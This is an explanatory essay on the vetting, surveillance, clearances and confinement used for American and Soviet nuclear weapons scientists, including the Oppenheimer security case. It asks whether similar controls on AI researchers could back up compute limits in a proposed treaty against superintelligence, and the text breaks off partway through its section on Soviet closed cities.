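# Surveillance, clearances and travel controls on nuclear weapons scientists, and whether they could be applied to AI researchers

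## Why control the people as well as the materials?

Since 1942, governments that build nuclear weapons have tried to control both the uranium and plutonium used in the weapons and the people who can design them. The United States started during the Manhattan Project, its wartime programme to build the first atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union soon set up its own system. Both states investigated their weapons scientists, watched them, housed many of them in guarded places and limited their travel. People who want to halt or slow the development of artificial intelligence now ask whether governments could control AI researchers, the people who do technical work on machine-learning systems, in similar ways. China took a step in this direction in 2026, when it restricted foreign travel by AI specialists.

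### Materials and knowledge

A nuclear weapon releases energy by splitting atomic nuclei in a very fast chain reaction. Only fissile material can sustain that reaction, and in practice weapon builders use plutonium or uranium enriched in the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium contains less than one per cent uranium-235, so a state has to build a plant to concentrate it. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and another plant has to extract it from the used fuel. These facilities are expensive, and reactors in particular are hard to hide because satellites can detect their cooling towers and heat.

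Producing nuclear material took more than 90 per cent of the effort in the Manhattan Project, according to Bunn (2021) in *Uranium enrichment, proliferation, safeguards*. Dennis notes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that after a year of operation the United States had only enough uranium-235 for the bomb it dropped on Hiroshima, and could not have made a second uranium bomb before January 1946. Material this scarce and conspicuous is a good point of control. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, applies its safeguards only to material, and Bunn adds that export controls overwhelmingly cover the technology for making it.

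A bomb also takes knowledge. Some of it is explicit, meaning that people can record it in words, numbers or drawings that others can copy. Even one measurement of this kind could matter. In 1940 physicists in the United States found that carbon absorbs few enough neutrons for graphite to work well in a reactor, and they withheld the result from publication. German scientists made errors in similar measurements and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, suggests that the German programme might have gone differently if it had had the American result, but the evidence supports no stronger claim.

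The rest is tacit knowledge, skill that people gain by practice, which is hard to write down and spreads mainly when people work together. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, give the example of riding a bicycle, which most riders could not explain and nobody teaches a child from a list of instructions. Laboratory work can also depend on tacit knowledge. Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley developed the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, and published many papers about it. Dennis reports that builders elsewhere still often failed until one of Lawrence's students helped them.

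The founders of Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first bombs, underestimated how much of this skill they would need. Their first plans, from late 1942, allowed for six theoretical physicists, twelve experimentalists, twenty assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, according to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. Much of the extra work was in tasks the physicists had assumed were simple practical matters, such as moulding high explosive into exact shapes without cracks or bubbles.

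Experienced designers stayed scarce for decades. Dennis estimates that the US laboratories need roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a weapons designer, and that the country had only 50 people at that level at the height of the Cold War. Livermore, the second US weapons laboratory, which opened in 1952, is the most telling case. Its designers could read everything Los Alamos had written down, but their first two test devices fizzled. They were also trying out new materials and a very different kind of weapon, so lack of practice does not explain the whole failure. Still, Dennis seems about right to conclude that a programme without tacit knowledge will probably take longer, cost more and fail more often in its early stages, but can succeed.

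Tacit knowledge also does not stay tacit for ever. Copying DNA by the polymerase chain reaction once required a technician with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine that does it.

### Five kinds of control on people

The nuclear states used five kinds of control on the people who held this knowledge.

- Vetting is the investigation of a person's background, loyalties and contacts, before secret work begins and often during it. It can lead to a security clearance, an official decision that the person may have access to secret information.
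- Compartmentalization means giving each worker only the information that the worker's own task requires.
- Confinement means making people live and work in a guarded place. Its fullest form was the closed city, a guarded settlement that people could enter, and in some periods leave, only with official permission.
- Exit control is any rule or practice by which a state stops a person from travelling abroad or emigrating.
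- Counterintelligence is work to detect and stop spying by foreign states.

Controls on people guard against different losses. Vetting and counterintelligence are meant to stop spies, who may only need to copy documents. Compartmentalization limits the damage that any one spy or careless talker can do. Confinement and exit controls keep skilled people in the country, which matters most for tacit knowledge, because it leaves with them.

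In the nuclear case, controls on people supplemented the control of materials. Secrecy about design delayed other countries, but the scarcity of material was the stronger barrier, and it still partly held when secrets leaked. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Soviet designers set out to copy it but still needed four years, in part because their country had to build the industry to make plutonium. Losing control of material is more worrying, because Bunn thinks that most states, and even some terrorist groups, could make at least a crude bomb if they got enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

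Materials and knowledge can't be fully separated, because making the material takes knowledge. Dennis counts the chemistry and machining of plutonium among the real secrets of the Manhattan Project, so controls on people also helped to keep the material scarce. But even after a secret got out, a government could still count, guard and search for the material itself.

### Why the question arises for AI

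In AI, the rough counterpart to fissile material is compute, the computing power used to train or run an AI system. Researchers often count it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Training the most capable systems takes thousands of specialised chips. A few factories make nearly all of these chips, and relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's stock, measured by performance.

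Detailed proposals to ban superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) therefore rely on limits on compute. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues draft a treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for a halt.

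Controls on compute weaken over time because better algorithms and training data keep lowering the compute that a given capability needs. Scher and colleagues use a threefold yearly fall, which comes from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a capability that took 10^24 FLOP at the start needs 10^24 / 3^t after t years. Once the requirement drops below 10^22 FLOP, after about 4.2 years, anyone could train such a system without approval or monitoring.

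The draft treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, outside monitored sites. If each chip manages about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take five years to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP and 18 days to complete a run of 10^22. The price of a given level of chip performance also falls by a factor of about 1.3 a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Combined with a threefold yearly gain from software, that would cut the cost of reaching a given capability about 900-fold in five years.

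Threefold may well be too low. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale and produced a central estimate of sixfold a year. The range was from no fall at all to fiftyfold, largely because estimates of how much extra compute helps differed between families of models. In 2026 Anson Ho, the lead author, wrote in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that his personal best guess was tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

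The highest estimates of yearly algorithmic progress come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with the least compute. The estimates range from 16-fold to 60-fold, depending on how the lines are averaged. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives one of the lowest estimates, about 1.6-fold when training data and model size stay fixed.

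Redoing the sum for each rate gives the following.

| Yearly fall | Source of the rate | FLOP needed after five years | Years until the need drops below 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach | 9.5 × 10^22 | 9.8 |
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | 4.1 × 10^21 | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 1.3 × 10^20 | 2.6 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 1.0 × 10^19 | 2.0 |
| 16-fold | MIRI, low figure | 9.5 × 10^17 | 1.7 |
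| 60-fold | MIRI, high figure | 1.3 × 10^15 | 1.1 |

The five-year figure in the bottom row is too low to be a credible forecast. One H100 performs that many operations in a few seconds, and a trend that steep would have to break long before then. The top row leaves out better data, but a reduction in training compute would harm a treaty just as much whether it came from data or from algorithms. The rows from threefold to tenfold seem the fairest guide, and they put the crossing between two years and a little over four. This is a judgement based on weak evidence. In October 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) found that estimates of the rate still differed by an order of magnitude.

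The same calculation applies to stronger systems. The largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If the compute needed to match those systems falls threefold each year, a training run within the treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP could match them after 4.2 years. If it falls tenfold each year, that would take two years.

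There is a decent argument that a ban would by itself slow the fall. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of the estimated efficiency gains to the move from an older network design to the transformer, which current language models use, and to a better balance between model size and training data. The benefit of both changes grows with the scale of training. If most progress is like this, capping compute would also prevent much of the gain in efficiency, and the table overstates the danger.

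But the experiments behind this result stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the extrapolation extends to 10^23. Epoch AI also points to a recent year in which capabilities rose without much growth in training compute. Average rates also hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

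If a government kept lowering the thresholds as training got cheaper, it would have to find and monitor ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to do so. Their treaty would therefore also prohibit "restricted research", meaning research that advances AI toward superintelligence or undermines verification (the methods a party uses to gain justified confidence that another is keeping the agreement). Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, also concludes that governments that wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably need some limits on research, but adds that limits on human researchers achieve far less if AI systems can do the research themselves.

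The nuclear comparison is weaker here. Better bomb design made the material go further too, and a US weapons designer whom MacKenzie quotes speaks of a hundredfold gain in the efficiency of fission weapons since 1945. But every design still needed plutonium or enriched uranium. Training an AI system will always need some compute, but nobody knows how little, and millions of people may turn out to own enough. Limits on compute would then fail, and controls on AI researchers would have to do alone what controls on weapons scientists did alongside controls on materials. Would they be enough, and would the researchers and the societies they live in accept them?

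## How did the United States select and watch its weapons scientists?

Scientists started the American controls before the Army was involved. In 1940 a committee of the National Research Council persuaded most US physicists to withhold sensitive papers on uranium fission. That summer the government created the National Defense Research Committee, run largely by civilian scientists, which required clearances for key staff and adopted compartmentalization. Quist, in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, thinks the committee's leaders did this partly to convince the armed services that academics could keep secrets. The Army inherited compartmentalization, though scientists later blamed the military for it.

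The Army took over the bomb programme in 1942 and greatly expanded these controls. After the war Congress wrote much of the system into law, and a later version of that law still governs access to nuclear weapons information.

### Wartime vetting and compartmentalization

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted security under his own command. A small group of Army counterintelligence officers under John Lansdale worked in the Pentagon under a cover name and in practice answered to Groves. In December 1943 Groves moved the group into the project, which set up its own counterintelligence detachment. The detachment eventually had eleven branch offices from New York to Pasadena, according to *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a history by the US government's National Counterintelligence Center.

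Every worker went through a background check. The FBI looked for a criminal record or ties to Axis sympathisers and sometimes questioned relatives and former employers. The check often took several weeks, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014). The project's own agents then looked harder at anyone whose first check had turned up something worrying, or too little to judge by. Scientists who had recently arrived from Axis-controlled Europe were a typical case. Trained people were scarce, so project leaders weighed the risk each person posed against what they could contribute. Groves wrote afterwards that finishing the bomb quickly had taken priority over everything else, including in decisions on clearances.

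The Army extended compartmentalization from research to almost every part of the project. Managers split up the blueprints of the production plants to reveal as little as possible to any one person. At the electromagnetic plant in Tennessee, which separated uranium-235, officials gave workers a plausible but false account of what they were making.

In June 1943, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed Los Alamos, agreed on a list with Groves and the head of the Chicago reactor laboratory. The list named the people at each laboratory who could exchange information with the other, and the subjects they could discuss. For the most sensitive questions, Oppenheimer or a chosen group leader had to go to Chicago and talk in person.

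Scientists had more freedom inside Los Alamos. Oppenheimer insisted that they be able to talk to each other, and in return accepted that the Army would seal off the site. The laboratory held a weekly colloquium on its work. Groves complained that people at the colloquium discussed too much of the overall project, and he and Oppenheimer compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians, according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*.

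### Surveillance at Los Alamos and beyond

One fence surrounded the whole community at Los Alamos and a second enclosed the technical area. At first, residents could leave the immediate vicinity only in emergencies. From autumn 1944 they could make trips nearby, though not to Santa Fe or Albuquerque, and Army security men in the surrounding towns helped enforce the limits. Truslow's official account in *Manhattan District History* (1973) adds that employees needed the Security Office's permission to take holidays and could not receive visitors. Their families could live on the site if there was housing, but not in any other town within 40 miles. Scientists needed approval from both Oppenheimer and the Security Office to visit another laboratory.

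The project began censoring mail in December 1943, after a false rumour that the Army was secretly reading residents' letters. The rumour started when someone opened a few letters by mistake. Groves ordered an investigation, which found no censorship, but the episode led the project to decide that censorship would be useful, and Oppenheimer approved it. Censors read all personal mail with the residents' knowledge. Security staff also reviewed every telegram and listened to some long-distance calls.

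The most important scientists lived under closer control. They travelled under code names, and agents accompanied Oppenheimer and a few others almost everywhere. In a July 1943 letter, which the Atomic Archive reproduces as *Oppenheimer's Travel Guidance*, Groves asked Oppenheimer not to fly and not to drive himself more than a few miles. These limits were mainly for his safety, but bodyguards could also report on the scientists they guarded.

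Groves's officers also used informants. From 1943 they placed undercover agents in offices, laboratories and plants, who set up listening posts and went through suspects' records. Outside the sites, permanent surveillance squads used telephoto lenses and hidden recorders, and posed as hotel clerks, electricians or gamblers.

According to the official history of the Manhattan Project, agents handled more than 1,500 cases in which project information had reached unauthorised people, more than 1,000 general investigations of subversion, about 200 cases of suspected sabotage and about 100 of suspected espionage. These figures come from *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, by the Federation of American Scientists, which tracks government secrecy and which Manhattan Project veterans helped to found.

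Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental. In 1943 agents investigated several Protestant ministers in the South who had preached about the energy in uranium-235, and traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. An employee who broke the rules usually got a reprimand and a warning about the Espionage Act. Agents never established a case of enemy sabotage. The figures measure the agents' effort better than the amount of spying, because the agents learned of the Soviet spies at Los Alamos only after the war.

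When agents suspected someone, they rarely needed to go to court. In 1943 they identified employees of the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley who were passing information to the Communist Party. The laboratory dismissed them and, when possible, the Army drafted them into harmless postings where it could keep watching them.

The government often could not have put a suspected scientist on trial. The FBI allegedly recorded Joseph Weinberg, a Berkeley physicist, sharing secret details with a Communist Party official, but the wiretap was illegal and prosecutors could not use it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *HUAC and the Manhattan Project* (2016). Revoking someone's access to secrets was much easier than convicting them of a crime, both during the war and in peacetime.

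The Army eased the limits on residents' travel after the war, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. CNM's college textbook *The History of New Mexico* reports that the fences stayed up until 1957 because residents demanded it, which suggests that some people living under such controls come to like parts of them.

### Why Groves cleared Oppenheimer

Oppenheimer looked like a security risk. In the 1930s he had joined organisations close to the Communist Party and given money to causes it supported, and his wife, brother and sister-in-law were former Communists. Groves knew this when he chose Oppenheimer to run Los Alamos in February 1943. Oppenheimer had only an interim clearance at the time.

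That spring Boris Pash, an Army counterintelligence chief on the West Coast, investigated suspected Soviet espionage at Berkeley. Several suspects were associates of Oppenheimer. On 29 June Pash reported that Oppenheimer might still have ties to the Communist Party. He suggested that Groves could replace Oppenheimer, train a deputy who might take over, or keep him in place under close watch.

Pash himself recommended the last course, so his objection was milder than people often suppose. He wanted Groves to tell Oppenheimer that the government knew about his past and would tolerate no leaks. Two counterintelligence agents would serve as Oppenheimer's bodyguards and monitor him. Pash expected him to cooperate because his reputation now depended on the bomb's success.

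Groves ordered Oppenheimer's clearance on 15 July. A few days later he told the security staff in writing to issue it regardless of the information they held, because Oppenheimer was "absolutely essential to the project". He had also studied the file and concluded that Oppenheimer was fundamentally loyal. In 1947 he told the Secretary of War that no agency responsible only for military security would have granted the clearance. Groves was also responsible for the bomb, so he had to consider how losing Oppenheimer would affect the project.

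The decision looks right in hindsight. Los Alamos had a working bomb within two and a half years, and no good evidence has emerged that Oppenheimer gave secrets to the Soviet Union. But Groves was relying heavily on his own judgment of Oppenheimer's character, and he soon had reason to worry about it. In late August Oppenheimer told Pash that a friend at the university had acted as a go-between for Soviet officials who wanted information from the Radiation Laboratory. He refused to name the friend until Groves ordered him to, and then identified him as Haakon Chevalier, who taught French literature at Berkeley. Oppenheimer kept his post, but the episode stayed in his file.

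### The Atomic Energy Act and the Q clearance

The Army's system needed a permanent legal basis after the war. The War Department backed the May-Johnson bill, which would have allowed military officers to run a new atomic energy agency. Many Manhattan Project scientists campaigned against it, and President Truman withdrew his support. Congress instead passed a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon as the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. A civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over from the Army on 1 January 1947.

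The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* treats this as a victory for the scientists, crediting them with both civilian control and looser limits on sharing research. The claim about looser limits is doubtful. Quist shows that McMahon's first draft would have left basic science free of controls, but Congress found it hard to separate basic science from related technical information. News of Soviet spying in the United States and Canada then strengthened the case for secrecy, and the final Act strictly controlled nearly all information about atomic energy.

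Congress created a legal category called Restricted Data. Its 1946 definition covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power. Such information is "born classified", meaning it is Restricted Data from the moment someone produces it until the government declassifies it, without any official having to decide that it is secret.

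Restricted Data also covers information that the government neither owns nor controls. Ordinary classification depends on an official's decision and mainly binds people who have agreed to keep the government's secrets. But if a physicist at a private company worked out a new bomb design without government help, the design would be Restricted Data at once, and the physicist could not lawfully share it with uncleared colleagues. A government that wanted to restrict AI research would also need to control information produced outside government, since most of the leading work happens in private companies.

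People who needed access to the most sensitive Restricted Data had to hold a Q clearance. Under the AEC's procedure, an employer put forward a candidate, who gave fingerprints and filled in a long questionnaire about past jobs, addresses, citizenship and memberships. Investigators then checked the answers and talked to people who knew the candidate.

The 1946 Act required the FBI to investigate candidates and report on their "character, associations, and loyalty". Congress later moved most routine cases to the civil service. Under the current law, *42 USC 2165*, the FBI must take over a case if evidence raises doubts about a person's loyalty.

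Officials then had to decide whether giving the person access would "endanger the common defense and security". This meant predicting the person's behaviour, so a candidate could fail without having done anything illegal. The law lets the agency employ someone before the investigation is complete if this is clearly in the national interest, and gives it wider freedom to do so in a declared war.

Hurried checks could miss serious problems. In January 1949 an engineering contractor began recruiting workers for the Pacific test site and sending them out after a check of police and FBI files in the Los Angeles area, which usually took only a few days. Full FBI investigations later produced considerable derogatory information about men already there. In August AEC security officials began insisting on a search of the FBI's central files in Washington, and the wait grew to at least 30 days.

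President Eisenhower raised the standard for employment across the civilian government in April 1953 with Executive Order 10450. Truman's earlier programme had looked mainly for disloyalty. Under the new order, an agency had to find that employing a person was "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security". The order listed drug addiction, heavy drinking and "sexual perversion" as relevant conduct, and agencies used it to dismiss large numbers of gay and lesbian employees. The order changed less at the AEC, which already judged character as well as loyalty, but the AEC now had to apply both standards when it reviewed old files.

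If AEC officials could not settle their doubts about a person, they sent the person a letter setting out the allegations. The person could answer in writing and ask for a hearing before a personnel security board, which normally had three members. The board could only make a recommendation. The AEC's management or, in exceptional cases, the commissioners made the final decision.

### How Oppenheimer lost his clearance

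Oppenheimer's case was the best known to go through this procedure. In 1947 the AEC had reviewed his file, including the FBI's material on his left-wing past, and let him keep his clearance. He then chaired the AEC's main scientific advisory committee, which in 1949 advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. That advice made him powerful enemies, including Lewis Strauss, who became chairman of the AEC in 1953.

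In November 1953 William Borden, until recently the chief of staff of the congressional committee on atomic energy, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. Eisenhower ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secrets while they investigated. By then Oppenheimer was only a part-time consultant to the Atomic Energy Commission and could have resigned quietly, but he asked for a hearing.

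Kenneth Nichols, the AEC's general manager and formerly the Army's district engineer on the Manhattan Project, set out the charges, usually counted as 24, in a letter of 23 December. All but the last concerned Oppenheimer's Communist associations, including the Chevalier affair, and nearly all of that material was old. The last concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

The hearing ran behind closed doors from 12 April to 6 May 1954. The board members were Gordon Gray, a university president and former Secretary of the Army; Thomas Morgan, an industrialist; and Ward Evans, a chemist. The AEC's rules called for an inquiry rather than a trial, but the hearing resembled a prosecution in which the accused had fewer protections than a court would have given him.

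Board members spent the week before the hearing reading FBI files with Roger Robb, the lawyer who presented the case against Oppenheimer. Oppenheimer's lead lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, had no clearance, so he could not read much of the evidence and had to leave the room when witnesses discussed secrets. The FBI was also tapping Oppenheimer's telephone, and it told Strauss what it learned about Oppenheimer's discussions with his lawyers.

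The most damaging testimony came from Oppenheimer himself. Army officers had secretly recorded his 1943 conversation with Pash about Chevalier, and Robb had the transcript. Under questioning, Oppenheimer admitted that he had invented much of the story he told Pash.

Groves also testified that he would be amazed if Oppenheimer ever committed a disloyal act, but that under his reading of the Atomic Energy Act he would no longer clear him. In 1943 Groves had been free to weigh Oppenheimer's value against the risk, and he believed the Act did not allow this.

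The board voted two to one against Oppenheimer on 27 May. All three members thought he was loyal, and they agreed that he had been unusually good at keeping secrets. Gray and Morgan gave four reasons for rejecting him anyway:

- He had shown a serious disregard for the requirements of the security system.
- He was open to influence by others.
- His conduct over the hydrogen bomb was disturbing.
- He had been less than candid in parts of his testimony.

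Evans, the only scientist on the board, objected that the AEC had known nearly all of this when it cleared Oppenheimer in 1947, and that Oppenheimer had since become less of a risk.

Nichols agreed with the majority, and on 29 June, the day before Oppenheimer's contract was due to run out, the commissioners upheld the result by four votes to one. Strauss and two others signed the main opinion, which rested on two of the statute's three criteria, character and associations. They found "fundamental defects" in his character, citing the Chevalier story and other falsehoods, and judged that his associations had gone beyond what was prudent. They said they had not held his views on the hydrogen bomb against him. Thomas Murray wrote separately that Oppenheimer was disloyal because he had not obeyed the security rules faithfully.

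Henry Smyth, a physicist and the lone dissenter, pointed out that the government had watched Oppenheimer for much of the previous eleven years. Agents had followed his movements and checked his mail and calls, and nothing in the record showed that he had revealed a secret. Smyth's argument is strong, because if years of close surveillance without any sign of wrongdoing don't count in a person's favor, later good conduct can never clear anyone with a suspicious past. The commissioners who voted against Oppenheimer had a point about his lies, which a security system can't easily ignore, but the lies were old and the AEC had already largely known about them.

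In 2014 the Energy Department, which inherited the AEC's records, declassified further transcripts of the hearing (*New Manhattan Project director documents released*, 2014). In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision. She found that the AEC had broken its own rules and treated him unfairly, but she did not decide whether he should have kept his clearance.

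### The clearance system today

The Energy Department still grants Q clearances, and a lower L clearance for less sensitive material. A Q clearance requires the same tier of background investigation as Top Secret, and an L clearance the same tier as Secret, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency carries out about 95 per cent of federal background investigations, but most agencies then decide their own cases.

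Since 2017 officials have judged every case against the same thirteen guidelines. These include allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and preference, debt, alcohol, drugs, crime, mental health, misuse of computers and the handling of protected information. Each guideline sets out what raises a concern and what can reduce it. Close relatives abroad, for example, matter more if a foreign government could put pressure on them. Officials are supposed to consider the whole person, but must resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security. A 1995 executive order bars them from inferring a security concern solely from a person's sexual orientation.

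When the Energy Department questions a person's clearance, it must give them a written statement of its concerns. The person can then have a hearing before an administrative judge, bring a lawyer and call witnesses, and can appeal to a panel if they lose. This procedure is fairer than the one Oppenheimer faced, but the person still has to show that their access would be safe. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), courts have generally refused to review the merits of clearance decisions.

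Clearance denial rates seem to vary a lot between agencies, though the evidence is old. In 2014 the National Security Agency reported denying 9.2 per cent of cases and the FBI reported denying 0.1 per cent, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Agencies counted denials in different ways, so much of the gap may not be real.

Investigators used to re-examine people at fixed intervals, normally every five years for a Q clearance. Agencies have been replacing this with continuous vetting, in which computers regularly check government and public records and alert officials to new information such as an arrest. An official then looks into the alert and decides whether it matters. This catches some problems years earlier than the old method would have. But it can miss a person who secretly copies documents, because the copying may leave no trace in the records being checked.

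#### How many people hold clearances

About 3.7 million people held a US security clearance at the end of the 2023 fiscal year, and about 1.26 million of those clearances were Top Secret. Jones's *Security Clearance Guide 2026*, a recruiter's guide, credits these figures to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The total was 5.1 million in 2013 and had fallen to about 4.2 million by 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink* (2016).

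There seems to be no reliable current figure for Q clearances alone. Even the Energy Department's total for all its cleared staff is doubtful. GAO found that two numbers in the department's data for one quarter of 2024 should have matched but did not. Across seven agencies, more than 60 per cent of the clearance statistics GAO examined were inaccurate or incomplete.

Numbers this large suggest that the government has ample administrative capacity to vet every researcher at the leading AI companies. Delay would be a bigger problem. The fastest 90 per cent of Top Secret cases at the Energy Department took 144 to 174 days on average in the 2024 fiscal year, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site. These figures are probably too low, because GAO found that an error by the main investigating agency had led the government to understate waiting times at more than 100 agencies from 2020 to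 2024.

AI may shorten the wait. In June 2026 the same agency said AI was cutting background checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). An official described a system that makes many very small decisions and then passes the results up to a human.

#### Travel, contacts and reliability

People with clearances must report much about their private lives, including their foreign travel. A 2017 directive requires them to submit an itinerary before any personal trip abroad and normally wait for approval, except for unplanned day trips to Canada or Mexico, which they can report afterwards. An agency can refuse permission if it thinks a trip poses an unacceptable risk. Anyone who goes anyway may lose the clearance, though the refusal does not in itself stop them from boarding a plane.

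Clearance holders must also report any contact with a suspected foreign intelligence officer, and any continuing relationship with a foreign national that involves affection, obligation or the exchange of personal information. People with Top Secret or Q clearances have further duties, such as reporting foreign bank accounts and property.

People who work directly with nuclear weapons or large amounts of weapons-usable material need both a Q clearance and membership in the Energy Department's Human Reliability Program. The armed forces run a similar scheme for their own personnel. Participants have medical and psychological assessments and a supervisor's review each year, and take random drug and alcohol tests. Managers can immediately remove a person from sensitive work over a concern about reliability, even if nobody doubts the person's loyalty, because an exhausted or severely depressed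 technician could cause an accident.

The programme covers particular jobs, chosen mainly because they give access to weapons or material. A designer who works only with calculations and computer models may therefore need just the Q clearance. The closest checks fall on people who could steal or misuse a weapon, not on everyone who knows how to design one.

#### Duties after leaving

Most of these controls end when a person gives up the clearance. Former weapons scientists no longer have to report their holidays or friendships, and continuous vetting stops. But the duty of secrecy lasts for life. People sign an agreement accepting this before they get access to classified material, and they must return any they hold when they leave. Someone who passes on Restricted Data to harm the United States or help another country can face life in prison.

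Like other Americans, former weapons scientists also need authorisation from the Energy Secretary before they help to produce plutonium or enriched uranium abroad, even if everything they contribute is unclassified. But a retired designer who keeps classified information secret and avoids that work can travel or settle in another country without asking permission from the department that once employed them.

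## How did the Soviet Union hold its weapons scientists in closed cities?

The Soviet Union kept confinement central to its control of weapons scientists, while the United States confined its own for only a few years and then relied mainly on clearances. Between 1946 and 1957 the Soviet government founded ten closed cities to design and make nuclear weapons. For roughly the first decade, residents could hardly leave them, even for a holiday.

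*New Perspectives on Russia's Ten Secret Cities* (Bukharin, Cochran and Norris, 1999) puts the combined population of the ten closed nuclear cities at about 750,000. *Russia's Ten Nuclear Cities* (Sokova) gives 600,000, a figure from a 1998 newspaper article. Only about 130,000 of these people worked at nuclear facilities. On the higher estimate, the cities held nearly six people for every nuclear worker, because workers had families and the families needed teachers, doctors and shops. A government that tried to confine AI researchers in the same way would also have to confine their families and the people who provided their services.

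### How the cities began

After the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, Stalin put Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, in charge of a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb. Beria could draw on guards, construction units and prisoners from the Gulag, the Soviet system of forced-labour camps. *Atomized urbanism* (Siddiqi, 2021) argues that the closed cities adopted the camps' physical isolation and their use of obscure names to conceal locations.

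Planners chose forests deep inland, mostly in the Urals and western Siberia, to hide the plants from spies and help them survive an atomic attack. Concealment sometimes decided the exact site. In November 1945 Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific director, warned Beria that cooling towers at the site proposed for the first plutonium plant would give off conspicuous steam, especially in winter. He wanted to build beside Lake Kyzyltash and use its water for cooling. Another official objected that enemy pilots could use the lake as a landmark. Kurchatov replied that the area had many lakes of much the same shape, and he got his way, according to Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*. The city of Ozersk grew up around the plant.

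Bukharin gives these dates and functions for the ten cities.

| Present name | Soviet code name | Founded | Main nuclear work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarov | Arzamas-16 | 1946 | Weapons design and assembly |
| Novouralsk | Sverdlovsk-44 | 1946 | Uranium enrichment |
| Ozersk | Chelyabinsk-40, later Chelyabinsk-65 | 1947 | Plutonium, weapon components |
| Lesnoy | Sverdlovsk-45 | 1947 | Uranium enrichment, later weapons assembly |
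| Seversk | Tomsk-7 | 1949 | Plutonium, uranium enrichment, weapon components |
| Zheleznogorsk | Krasnoyarsk-26 | 1950 | Plutonium |
| Trekhgorny | Zlatoust-36 | 1952 | Weapons assembly |
| Zarechny | Penza-19 | 1955 | Weapons assembly |
| Zelenogorsk | Krasnoyarsk-45 | 1956 | Uranium enrichment |
| Snezhinsk | Chelyabinsk-70 | 1957 | Weapons design |

Sarov, a small town about 400 kilometres from Moscow, was the Soviet counterpart of Los Alamos. The government founded its first nuclear weapons laboratory there on 13 April 1946, with the physicist Yuli Khariton as chief designer, and research began in spring 1947. Security troops started building the perimeter that summer and had sealed off the town by 1948. By 1999 Sarov had about 83,000 people, of whom 18,000 worked at the design institute and another 3,000 to 5,000 at a weapons assembly plant.

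In July 1954 the government decided to create a second design centre at Snezhinsk, 20 kilometres north of Ozersk. It wanted two institutes that could review each other's work, and a better chance that one would survive a war. About a third of the staff of the Arzamas-16 design centre moved there. By 1957 the new institute was helping to design and test the first thermonuclear weapon that the Soviet Union deployed. Moving so many experienced people probably gave Snezhinsk an easier start than Livermore had, though Snezhinsk also joined work already under way at Arzamas-16.

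### The fence and the rules for leaving

Arzamas-16 occupied a restricted area of 232 square kilometres, mostly forest and test grounds, behind a double fence. The laboratories and plants stood in separate technical areas with their own double or triple fences. In 1947 Stalin signed a decree assigning 1,400 guards to the site.

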